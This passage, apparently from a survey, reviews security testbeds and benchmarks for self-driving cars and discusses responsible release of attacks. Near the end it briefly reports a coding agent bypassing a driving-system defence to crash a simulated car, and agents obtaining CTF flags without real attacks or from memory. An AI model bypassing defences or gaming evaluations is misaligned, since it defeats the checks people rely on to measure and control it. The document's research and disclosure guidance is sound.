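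HackCar's builders conclude that it behaves similarly to an unmodified production car, but their evidence covers only network traffic. Using 60 seconds of data, they compared the load on HackCar's network with the load from the production car's most frequent messages. The two were similar, largely because the builders had chosen to send HackCar's messages at the same rate. The comparison does not show whether the two cars brake alike.

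### The JetRacer and ROSMaster X3 study

HackCar finds obstacles with lidar, so it cannot show the effect of a misleading picture. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used two small vehicles that steer by camera, a JetRacer and a ROSMaster X3. Both follow a marked track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network uses the lower half of each picture to choose a point on the road to steer towards.

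The researchers tested five classes of attack. FGSM and PGD are standard methods for calculating changes to a picture that mislead a network, FGSM in one step and PGD in several. Man-in-the-middle attacks replace data as it passes between parts of the software, and denial-of-service attacks delay or drop pictures. The phantom attack projects false lane lines onto the floor. It works from outside the car, while the other four assume the attacker has already broken into the car's software.

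The group ran each attack ten times and made another ten runs without an attack. Each attack run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. The group kept the lighting within 5 per cent of a fixed level and cleaned the track before each session. The main results all come from the X3. Steering deviation is the difference between the steering value during the attack and the average value in normal driving.

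| Attack | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| False steering command | 0.72 | 2% | 0% |
| PGD | 0.42 | 3,360% | 69% |
| Artificial camera picture | 0.34 | 9% | 1% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.27 | −7% | −4% |
| FGSM | 0.27 | 24% | 21% |
| Noise in the picture | 0.20 | 8% | 1% |
| Dropped pictures | 0.08 | 25% | 75% |
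| Delayed pictures | 0.07 | 1,317% | 75% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each class of attack leaves its own "fingerprint", which a defence could use to recognise it. For example, a false steering command changes the steering a lot but barely affects the processing time.

Some of these fingerprints come from the way the group ran the attacks. PGD made processing about 35 times as slow because the attack program ran on the car's own computer. An attacker who prepared a pattern in advance would not cause this delay, so an alarm based on processing time would miss it. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a testbed that avoids part of this problem. A small robot called a Duckiebot sends its pictures to a server, which runs the detector and returns driving commands. Attack calculations on the server do not slow the robot's computer,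 although they can still delay the commands.

The PGD steering result is also hard to interpret, because random noise may have caused much of the deviation. The program could change each pixel value by up to 1 on the network's internal scale, or about 57 of 255 brightness levels. It started with random noise of up to that size, then took ten calculated steps of 0.01, which together could change a pixel value by at most a tenth of the limit. A run with the noise alone would have shown how much of the deviation it caused.

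Steering deviation is a poor measure for the last two attacks in the table. If a picture arrives late, the car may send an ordinary steering command at the wrong moment, which will barely change the deviation. The group did not measure the car's actual path or count how often it left the lane. Although the tests used a physical vehicle, their results are mostly component-level.

Nguyen and colleagues give four reasons for testing no defences:

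- A defence changes the software, which makes it harder to tell what the attack itself did.
- Heavy defences need more computing power than these small vehicles have.
- A fixed system without defences makes runs easier to repeat and compare.
- They wanted to describe the attacks first and leave defences to later work.

The first and third are good reasons to include runs without a defence, but they do not rule out adding runs with one. The four-condition test keeps the two kinds of run separate. The second is an obstacle, but a defence designer also needs to know about it. The car has 33 milliseconds to run its network on each picture and 100 milliseconds from taking the picture to moving the motors, so a designer can reject any defence that makes the car exceed these limits.

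The study also helps a designer decide what to monitor. For instance, checking processing time cannot catch a false steering command, but checking who sent the command might. The false-alarm rate is unknown, because nobody built such an alarm and ran it on normal drives. The results also don't show whether an attacker could hide the fingerprints, or whether the car could recover after an alarm. They may not apply to ordinary cars, because the X3's wheels let it move sideways.

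### From a model car to road speed

Stopping distance has two parts:

- Stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The table uses the 0.1-second delay limit from the X3 study and a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared from the PASS stop-sign tests.

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
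| 2 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.59 m | 0.79 m |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 1.3 m | 26.4 m | 27.8 m |

A car at 30 mph is about seven times as fast as the X3 at its normal top speed but needs 35 times the distance to stop. HackCar's lidar has a range of 10 metres, which would be more than enough at 2 metres per second but too short for an emergency stop at 30 mph. If an attack cuts the frame rate from 30 pictures a second to 7.5, a car at 30 mph travels 1.8 metres between pictures, compared with at most 27 centimetres for the X3. The small steering deviation in the table above is therefore not evidence that a full-size car would stay in its lane.

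Engineers who work with scale models deal with this by matching ratios that have no units, such as speed² / (deceleration × length). *A feedback linearisation algorithm for single-track models with structural stability properties* (2020) uses a 1:10 car for aggressive manoeuvres and explains that the equations for the model and the real vehicle have the same solutions once every parameter is scaled. Scaling every parameter is difficult. *Development of a Scaled Setup for Experimental Study* (2025) lists 13 such ratios for a study of energy use in turns, and its model car needed modifications to bring the ratios close to those of a Rivian pickup. *Using Buckingham's π Theorem for Multi-System Learning Transfer* (2023) uses six ratios to describe a manoeuvre that ends at a standstill, which allows three different vehicles to share data.

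Two ratios are enough to show why this is difficult in a security test:

- Braking ratio = speed² / (deceleration × length)
- Timing ratio = speed × delay / length

Suppose a 1:10 model drives at 2 metres per second and has the same braking deceleration and delay as a full-size car. Its braking ratio matches the full-size car's at 6.3 metres per second (14 mph), but its timing ratio matches the full-size car's at 20 metres per second (45 mph).

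A builder can fix this by limiting the model's deceleration to a tenth of the full-size car's, or 0.34 metres per second squared. The model then needs 5.9 metres to brake and the full-size car at 45 mph needs 59 metres, so both ratios match. Because time runs at the same rate for both cars, the frame rate and the tracker's memory can stay the same. This works for gentle braking in a straight line, but it cannot reproduce a skid because the model's tyres never come close to losing their grip.

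Camera height has to be scaled as well. A full-size car's camera 1.3 metres above the road looks down at 3.7 degrees at a marking 20 metres ahead. A model with its camera at 13 centimetres has the same view of a marking 2 metres ahead, provided the marking is also a tenth of the size. If the builder instead uses a full-size marking 20 metres ahead, the angle falls to 0.4 degrees and the camera sees the marking almost edge-on. A patch that fails in this test might still work on a full-size car.

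Some results depend much less on size. If a controller accepts a false CAN message on a model car, the same controller with the same software will accept it on a full-size car. The car's response still depends on its speed and weight.

### A stationary car in front of a screen

The organisers of the AutoDriving CTF planned to use a real car without letting it move. In the announcement that Dark Tangent posted for 2021, the car stands on a rack with a monitor in front of its windscreen camera. The monitor shows a road with a player's pattern on it, and openpilot responds with steering commands. Because the car cannot follow them, the organisers intercept the commands and feed them to a motion model, which calculates how far the car would have moved sideways.

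The camera, openpilot and its commands are real in this setup. The road and the car's movement are simulated, and so is the response of the tyres and steering. For a small constant steering error, a basic motion model gives:

- Sideways drift = speed² × steering error × time² / (2 × wheelbase)

If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase are off by 0.2 degrees, the car drifts about a metre in two seconds at 20 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, it drifts only 26 centimetres in the same time. The speed the organisers enter into the model can therefore decide whether an attack succeeds.

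It is also unclear whether the test would have been closed-loop. The announcement mentions a road video, and if this is a recording, the test would have been open-loop. After the car's calculated position had drifted half a metre, the camera would still show the view from the middle of the lane, so openpilot could not correct the error. To close the loop, the organisers would have to send the calculated position back to a simulator and redraw the road from there. Even then, a monitor cannot match the brightness of sunlight, and its flat picture has no real depth.

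The organisers can observe less in cars without open software, so they planned to judge attacks on those cars by what the dashboard displayed. Wang, Xie and colleagues used the same limited measure.

All the 2021 challenges ran in simulators in the end. number6 announced the stationary car again for 2022, with players using the internet to change the road signs shown on the monitor. In its 2024 announcement, DEF CON did not mention the stationary car and instead offered visitors a driving game with a steering wheel. None of the three announcements includes a result from the car.

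### MetAdv's link between CARLA and physical vehicles

*MetAdv* is meant to test the same attack in a simulator and then on a real car. Its software has three layers. The top layer gives users a common set of commands for choosing attacks and controlling tests. The middle layer runs the scenario in CARLA, and the bottom layer passes CARLA's control commands to physical vehicles. These include two small laboratory robots, LIMO and JetBot, and cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, Xpeng and Luxeed.

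People can also take part in tests, either in a driving-simulator cockpit, where they can interrupt the software under test, or in a real car, where the platform records every time the driver takes over. The platform can also record brain activity and eye movements. The developers suggest comparing how often drivers take over to measure how well a system withstands attacks. A nervous driver will take over more often than a calm one, so the same drivers also need to be tested without an attack.

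The published description is three pages long and contains no measurements. It does not explain what the physical car's sensors detect while CARLA runs the scenario, or how their data returns to the simulator. Without those details, another group cannot tell which parts of a test on a Tesla would be physical. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has the narrower aim of keeping small physical robots synchronised with their virtual counterparts in CARLA. It reports experimental results for perception, planning and control.

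### Full-size cars on closed sites

*A Practical Guide to Building a White-Box End-to-End Autonomous Driving Testbed*, by Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues at Waseda University in Japan, describes how they connected Autoware to a drive-by-wire vehicle, which software can steer and brake electronically. They presented the testbed in 2025 with videos of emergency stops and of attacks on pedestrian detection. They also documented the problems they met when connecting the software to the hardware, which other groups usually have to work out on their own.

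The summary of the demonstration does not name the vehicle. The entry for *Understanding the impact of adversarial inputs on autonomous driving systems* in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, lists two Autoware vehicles at the group's Honjo campus. One is a Toyota COMS, a tiny electric car passed on by a departing professor. The other is a PIXKIT borrowed from the research institute RIKEN. The three-year grant of 42.4 million yen funded several teams, so it is not the price of a testbed.

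A full-size car can also be tested in virtual traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of Autoware on a Lincoln MKZ at Mcity, a closed test site in Michigan. The car has lidar, radar, a camera, precise satellite positioning and motion sensors. The testers can draw virtual vehicles into the camera images, which tests the whole driving stack, or send the vehicles' positions directly to the planner. A collision with a virtual vehicle injures nobody, and the testers can replay the same traffic. But if the test involves a patch on a virtual truck, the result again depends on how well the truck is rendered in the camera images.

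A research car also needs constant upkeep. In *Driving On*, Meka, Gutha and colleagues (2026) describe having to revise the vehicle interfaces and remove old custom software to update their car to a newer version of Autoware. A defence that worked before such an update needs retesting afterwards, and a group that wants to repeat an older result has to keep the old software working.

### Comparing the platforms

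The table gives the details a group would need to choose or copy a platform. "Not stated" means the detail is missing from the published descriptions cited above.

| Platform | Sensors | Speed | Safety measures | Help with repeating a test | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMN with CARLA | Simulated | Set in the simulator | No moving vehicle | Open designs; software copy | About $210 a set |
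| ROSMaster X3 | One camera | 1–2 m/s | Low speed; limits on steering and acceleration | Fixed 13-second procedure; promised data release | Not stated |
| HackCar | Lidar | Only motor speed stated | Small vehicle; automatic braking | Public designs | Not stated |
| Stationary car | Windscreen camera | Set in the motion model | Car fixed on a rack | The same pictures for every player | Not stated |
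| MetAdv | Depend on the vehicle | Not stated | Driver can take over | Common commands for all vehicles | Not stated |
| Waseda vehicle | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Open driving stack; integration guide | Not stated |

A group can also combine simulation with tests on vehicle hardware and a full-size car. To test a stop-sign defence, it could measure the processing delay on a small driving computer, measure the braking distance of a borrowed car on a closed road, and enter both numbers into the simulator. It would then need the full-size car for only a few more runs, at the speeds where the simulated car barely stops in time.

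## Keeping the benchmark usable, fair and safe to share

A benchmark can stop working when a service it depends on shuts down, even if its own files haven't changed. On 1 January 2022, the electronics company LG suspended development of SVL, the simulator used by the PASS prototype. The source code stayed on GitHub, but the last version needed LG's cloud service, WISE, to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG promised only a "reasonable effort" to keep the WISE website online until 30 June. It had no plans to publish the service's code or to hand the project to anyone else.

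LG had to move its engineers to work that mattered more to its business, according to minutes the Autoware Foundation (2022) posted that month. Foundation members asked whether SVL could run without a cloud login. LG replied that users might be able to load local files from the command line, but it lacked the resources to open-source every map, every vehicle and the interface.

Volunteers then wrote SORA-SVL, a replacement for WISE that runs on the user's computer. Users install it with Docker, a program that packages software with the libraries it needs. They then download the maps and vehicles from a Google Drive folder and change a settings file so that SVL connects to the local service. After that, SVL can run simulations controlled by the user's program. The developers' to-do list still includes uploading sensor configurations and creating simulation templates, which would help security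 researchers build new tests. They also plan to find another home for the maps, because SORA-SVL would be hard to install if the shared folder disappeared.

SVL remained in use for years. In its 2024 announcement, DEF CON still named it, alongside CARLA, as a simulator for the AutoDriving CTF.

### Lost scores and unreleased code

The CARLA Leaderboard is still running, but its old records of how well each agent drove disappeared when it moved to a new website in 2025, as Wong and colleagues note. They had picked their targets from the best entries of 2019 to 2023. Anyone who installs one of those agents today has to look for its original score in a paper to check that it still drives as well. The agents themselves are easier to find, because PCLA distributes many of them with their weights.

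PASS has the opposite problem, since its results are public but its code may not be. In their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues promised to release the whole platform as open source and to run tests remotely for groups without the necessary hardware. In November 2025, the project page still offered the code only to selected collaborators, who had to request access by email. A March 2026 copy of the GitHub listing for their research group, ASGuard-UCI, shows a public repository called "pass-2022", but it has no description and the project page links to a different repository. The listing is therefore weak evidence that PASS is now public. The group does share other work, including code for several attacks and a tool that tests planners.

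There is no sign of a public release of the AutoDriving CTF's components either. To test a new defence, a researcher would need the back end that runs the driving software in each challenge, but number6 linked only to videos, a summary and press reports.

Shen and colleagues found little shared code, but they covered only work published up to 2021, and no one seems to have repeated their count for later work. They also suggest two ways to share attacks that depend on custom equipment. Researchers can publish the circuit diagrams, parts lists and procedures, as one group did for a lidar attack that others then rebuilt. They can also publish code that models the attack's effect on the sensor data, which is enough for a simulation.

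More recent surveys still show little common ground. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, found that studies of sensor attacks measure success so differently that nobody can compare the attacks' impact. Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*, found that no single simulation environment had become the standard. Most researchers assemble their own tools, and a result about a defence often holds only in the set-up that produced it. Sghaier and colleagues cover topics from hacked Jeeps to false lidar points, so one simulator is unlikely to suit every study. CARLA is close to a standard for camera attacks, but two groups using it may still choose different agents, roads and scores.

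### ADSecData: sharing recordings

*ADSecData Platform* (Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2025) shares data instead of a simulator. In his doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, Roberts (2025) argues that shared simulation platforms such as PASS get limited use because companies that operate automated vehicles tend to have their own customised ones. He also found no public security dataset that recorded how an automated vehicle moved during an attack.

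The ADSecData method has four stages. The researcher first adds an attack to a driving scenario, preferably one from an existing safety-testing library. They then run the scenario in a simulator or on a test site, check the results for errors, and publish the data with labels and documentation. The first datasets come from an electric shuttle and its simulated copy:

| Attack | Source of the data | Number of simulations |
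|---|---|---|
| False lidar points while the shuttle overtakes | CARLA | Over 1,200 |
| Position shifted by up to about 1 metre | A simple simulator without sensors | Over 900, including the delays below |
| Position messages delayed by 0.3, 0.6 or 1 second | The same simple simulator | Counted above |
| GPS spoofing | The real shuttle, during a three-month trial in a northern European city | None |

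Each attack has a matching attack-free dataset. One label marks when the attack is active, and another gives its strength. A tester can therefore measure how long an alarm takes to detect an attack and how often it raises false alarms. The spoofing data from the real shuttle is especially useful because a simulator's designers may not think of everything that happens on a city street.

Like other open-loop tests, recordings can show that an alarm would have sounded, but not whether the shuttle would then have stopped safely. The data come from a single type of vehicle, so a detector may learn how this shuttle drives instead of what an attack looks like. Under the project's own quality rules, data should be no more than about five years old, so these first datasets will be due for replacement around 2030.

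### A release checklist

The failures above suggest what a benchmark's makers should publish on the first day:

| Item | What to include | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen software image | Simulator, driving stack and scoring program in one package that runs offline | A company shuts down a server |
| Model weights | The exact files, with checksums | Two groups attack different networks with the same name |
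| Maps and vehicles | Copies inside the package | A download link stops working |
| Seeds | Every seed for the public scenarios | Groups test in different traffic |
| Reference attack | An attack that works, and a random pattern or signal for comparison | A faulty installation makes the target look safe |
| Reference defence | A simple defence with its settings | Nobody can tell whether a new defence is an improvement |
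| Expected outputs | Logs and scores from repeated runs | Users cannot check their installation |
| Licence | Permission to copy, change and share every part | Volunteers may not repair an abandoned benchmark |
| Maintainer | A named person, a successor and a date until which support is certain | Nobody answers bug reports |
| Low-cost mode | A smaller test for an ordinary laptop | Only well-funded groups can take part |

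Docker is a common way to fix a benchmark's software versions. *Safebench Challenge* (2023), a contest for attacks on driving systems and defences against them, asked teams to submit their programs inside a Docker image it supplied, so that every entry ran with the same libraries. An image still relies on the graphics driver of the computer it runs on, so the benchmark's makers should record the driver version too.

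A licence only helps with the parts it covers. LG's licence let users change SVL and share the result as long as they did not sell it, and GitHub users had made more than 500 copies of the project. But the licence did not help with WISE, because LG never released WISE's code.

The expected outputs need to include the variation between runs. If the reference attack succeeded in nine of ten runs for the makers and six of ten for a new user, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.30, so the difference may be chance. Even four successes for the new user would give a p-value of 0.06. Ten runs will therefore reveal only a serious installation error.

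For a more sensitive check, the benchmark can include a few hundred saved camera pictures with the detector's output for each. The detector should produce almost the same numbers on any computer, so even a small difference suggests that the weights or settings are wrong. These pictures can also be the low-cost mode for component-level tests, because they require no simulator. For planning attacks, a simple simulator like the one in ADSecData is enough. Roberts ran CARLA on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, which few students have at home.

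The makers should also put a copy in a public archive, since a research group's website rarely stays online after the group's funding ends. For example, an archive of the US Department of Transportation holds about 24 megabytes of data from *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, a simulation of false messages between vehicles. Additional data and software are on GitHub, where the owner can delete them, so archiving those too would be safer.

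### Public scenarios and hidden tests

Once the scenarios are public, people will tune their work to them. A defender who knows all 45 combinations of speed, light and weather can adjust a detector until it handles those 45 without making it any better on other roads. Researchers can do this without meaning to cheat, just by keeping whatever changes raise the score.

Organisers can keep teams from tuning their defences to the test scenarios by publishing some scenarios for practice and keeping others secret. Berkeley RDI's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), a contest for AI agents that find software flaws, released only some of its tasks for development. In a driving benchmark, teams would submit a packaged defence and the organisers would run it on the secret scenarios.

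Hidden scenarios still leak information if teams can submit as often as they like. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a defence, each with a true block rate of half of all attacks, and the organisers test every version on 30 hidden scenarios. If the versions' results are independent, the top scorer will on average appear to block about two-thirds. Organisers can limit the number of submissions, or decide the final ranking on a second hidden set that they use only once.

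Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Organisers can publish a checksum of the hidden files before the contest and the files themselves afterwards. Anyone can then confirm that the organisers did not change the test after seeing the entries. The old hidden set becomes next year's practice set, and the organisers write a new hidden set.

After the scenarios are renewed, a defence may score lower because it was overfitted to the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Comparing it with the reference defence helps to show which. Suppose a new defence blocks 80 per cent of attacks on the old set and 50 per cent on the new one. If the reference defence blocks 40 per cent on both, overfitting is the more likely explanation. If the reference defence also falls by 30 points, the new scenarios are probably harder.

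Wong and colleagues propose a leaderboard on which some teams develop attacks on CARLA agents and others develop stronger agents. The test would be continually renewed as teams added new attacks for later agents to withstand. The organisers would have to rerun old entries against new attacks to keep scores from different months comparable.

### When AI agents solve the challenges

A security challenge can now become too easy within minutes of its release. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a competitor's account of that year's contest at the BSidesSF security conference in San Francisco, reports that sixteen teams solved everything and that the top ten had fully automated the work. The writer had come fifth the year before, competing alone, and estimated placing about 75th in 2026 without AI. Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) reports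 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

There is less evidence on automotive challenges. In August 2026, the security company AUTOCRYPT won the Car Hacking Village contest at DEF CON, where 83 teams competed. According to AUTOCRYPT, its team was the first to complete every challenge and needed 25 of the 50 hours. In its press release, AUTOCRYPT (2026) credits both AI analysis and expert judgement but does not separate their contributions, so the win does not show what AI can do alone.

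*CyberLLM* (2026) describes a system that detects automotive security problems and can generate and replay exploits, which lets its developers measure attack and defence on the same scenarios. They evaluated it on a hand-labelled collection of automotive examples. The system combines language models with conventional analysis programs, so its results do not measure what the models can do alone either. For driving behaviour, the best evidence is still the Autoware experiment by Benaharon and colleagues, in which a coding agent bypassed the defence and made the simulated car crash.

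A challenge that every team solves no longer helps to rank them, but it remains useful for teaching and for checking that an update has not broken the testbed. Memorised challenges are worse because they still affect the ranking, which then partly reflects which models have seen the answers. *CTFusion* (2026) therefore tests AI agents on contests that are still in progress. Its agents solved 14.4 per cent of the challenges in an older public collection but only 6.3 per cent of live ones. The live challenges may have been harder, but published solutions did help the agents in another test, where web search raised their score from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent and several answers came from such solutions.

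In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six AI models on 240 challenges to see how agents reach their answers. Depending on the collection of challenges, only 62 to 87 per cent of the flags came with evidence that the agent had carried out an attack. When they counted only those flags, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 per cent and the ranking changed.

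Human reviewers classed only nine of the 1,056 recovered flags as recalled from training. Far more often, the flag appeared in the target's output without a demonstrated attack, which suggests that some challenges leave their answers too exposed. Memory may still have a larger effect than those nine cases indicate, because an agent that remembers the method and then carries it out would count as having solved the challenge properly.

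Driving challenges are partly protected against memorised answers, since there is no secret string to remember and the car has to leave its lane. But an agent can copy a published pattern that worked the year before. Organisers can test for this by submitting last year's winning entries to each new edition. If an old pattern still works, they can retrain the detector or move the sign until the pattern fails, then confirm that their own new solution succeeds. They should also keep the detector and tracker logs from every winning run to check whether the car crashed because of the intended weakness or a fault in the simulator.

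### Deciding what is safe to publish

A planted bug carries little risk because it exists only in the benchmark. Someone who learns to exploit it gains a general skill but cannot use the exploit on any car. By contrast, anyone with the right equipment can repeat a working attack on a production car until the manufacturer repairs every vehicle.

That distinction no longer holds when the benchmark and real vehicles share code or models. DEF CON announced challenges with parts of Apollo, Autoware and openpilot for its 2024 contest. Openpilot supports more than 100 car models, according to ASGuard-UCI's listing, and Roberts's shuttle carries passengers and runs Autoware. An unreported bug in an unchanged part of either program could therefore affect people on the road. Wong and colleagues describe the equivalent risk for learned models, in which an attacker downloads public weights that the target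 vehicle also uses.

An attack may also transfer to a similar network that its designer never saw. Tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues on commercial cars suggest that sign-hiding patterns rarely transfer, but the few exceptions are reason enough for builders to test for it.

The table suggests a release policy for each kind of material.

| Material | Risk to vehicles in use | Suggested release |
|---|---|---|
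| Planted bug and its exploit | Very low, if the original program lacks the bug | Public at once |
| Attack on a network trained only for the benchmark | Low, unless it transfers | Public after tests on widely used models |
| New flaw in Apollo, Autoware or openpilot | High until users install a repair | Public after the developers have had time to fix it |
| Pattern that fools a model in cars on sale | High, and retraining may not remove it | Public scores; pattern only for known researchers |
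| Messages recorded from a production car | Depends on whether they can control the car | Public with the dangerous content altered |
| Plans for spoofing equipment | High, because the equipment may work on many cars | Public model of the attack's effect; plans on request |

*CarDS* (Hellemans, Hamborg and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to release recorded messages. The team recorded more than nine hours of traffic on the internal networks of a commercial electric car from 2020. Before publishing the data, they changed the attack messages so that nobody could replay them directly to control critical functions. They also replaced the vehicle's identification number, removed the manufacturer's name and withheld their notes on what the signals mean. Anyone who finds a remaining danger can report it, and the team promises to confirm receipt within five working days. It may restrict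 access while it investigates.

A detector trained on altered messages may learn to recognise the alteration and then miss the original attack. Hellemans and colleagues could reduce this problem by testing promising detectors in-house on the unaltered data and publishing only the scores.

For flaws in shared software, the builder should contact the developers before releasing the benchmark and agree on a publication date. Fixes can come quickly. Apollo's and Autoware's developers took no more than a month to fix the problems that Cheng and colleagues reported. Learned models are harder to repair, since a retrained network may still fail on the same pattern or a slightly different one, so it is safer to build the public challenge around an older or specially trained network.

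AI agents that solve hacking challenges in minutes can probably rebuild a simple exploit from its description, so keeping the code private delays an attacker less than it used to. It also hinders defenders, who need working attacks to test against.

Staged access is a reasonable compromise if each stage has an end date. The builder might give access only to the developers for the first three months, add known research groups for the next six, and then open it to everyone unless the attack still works on cars in use. PASS had no timetable, and more than three years after its announcement, researchers outside the selected group still had to ask for the code by email.
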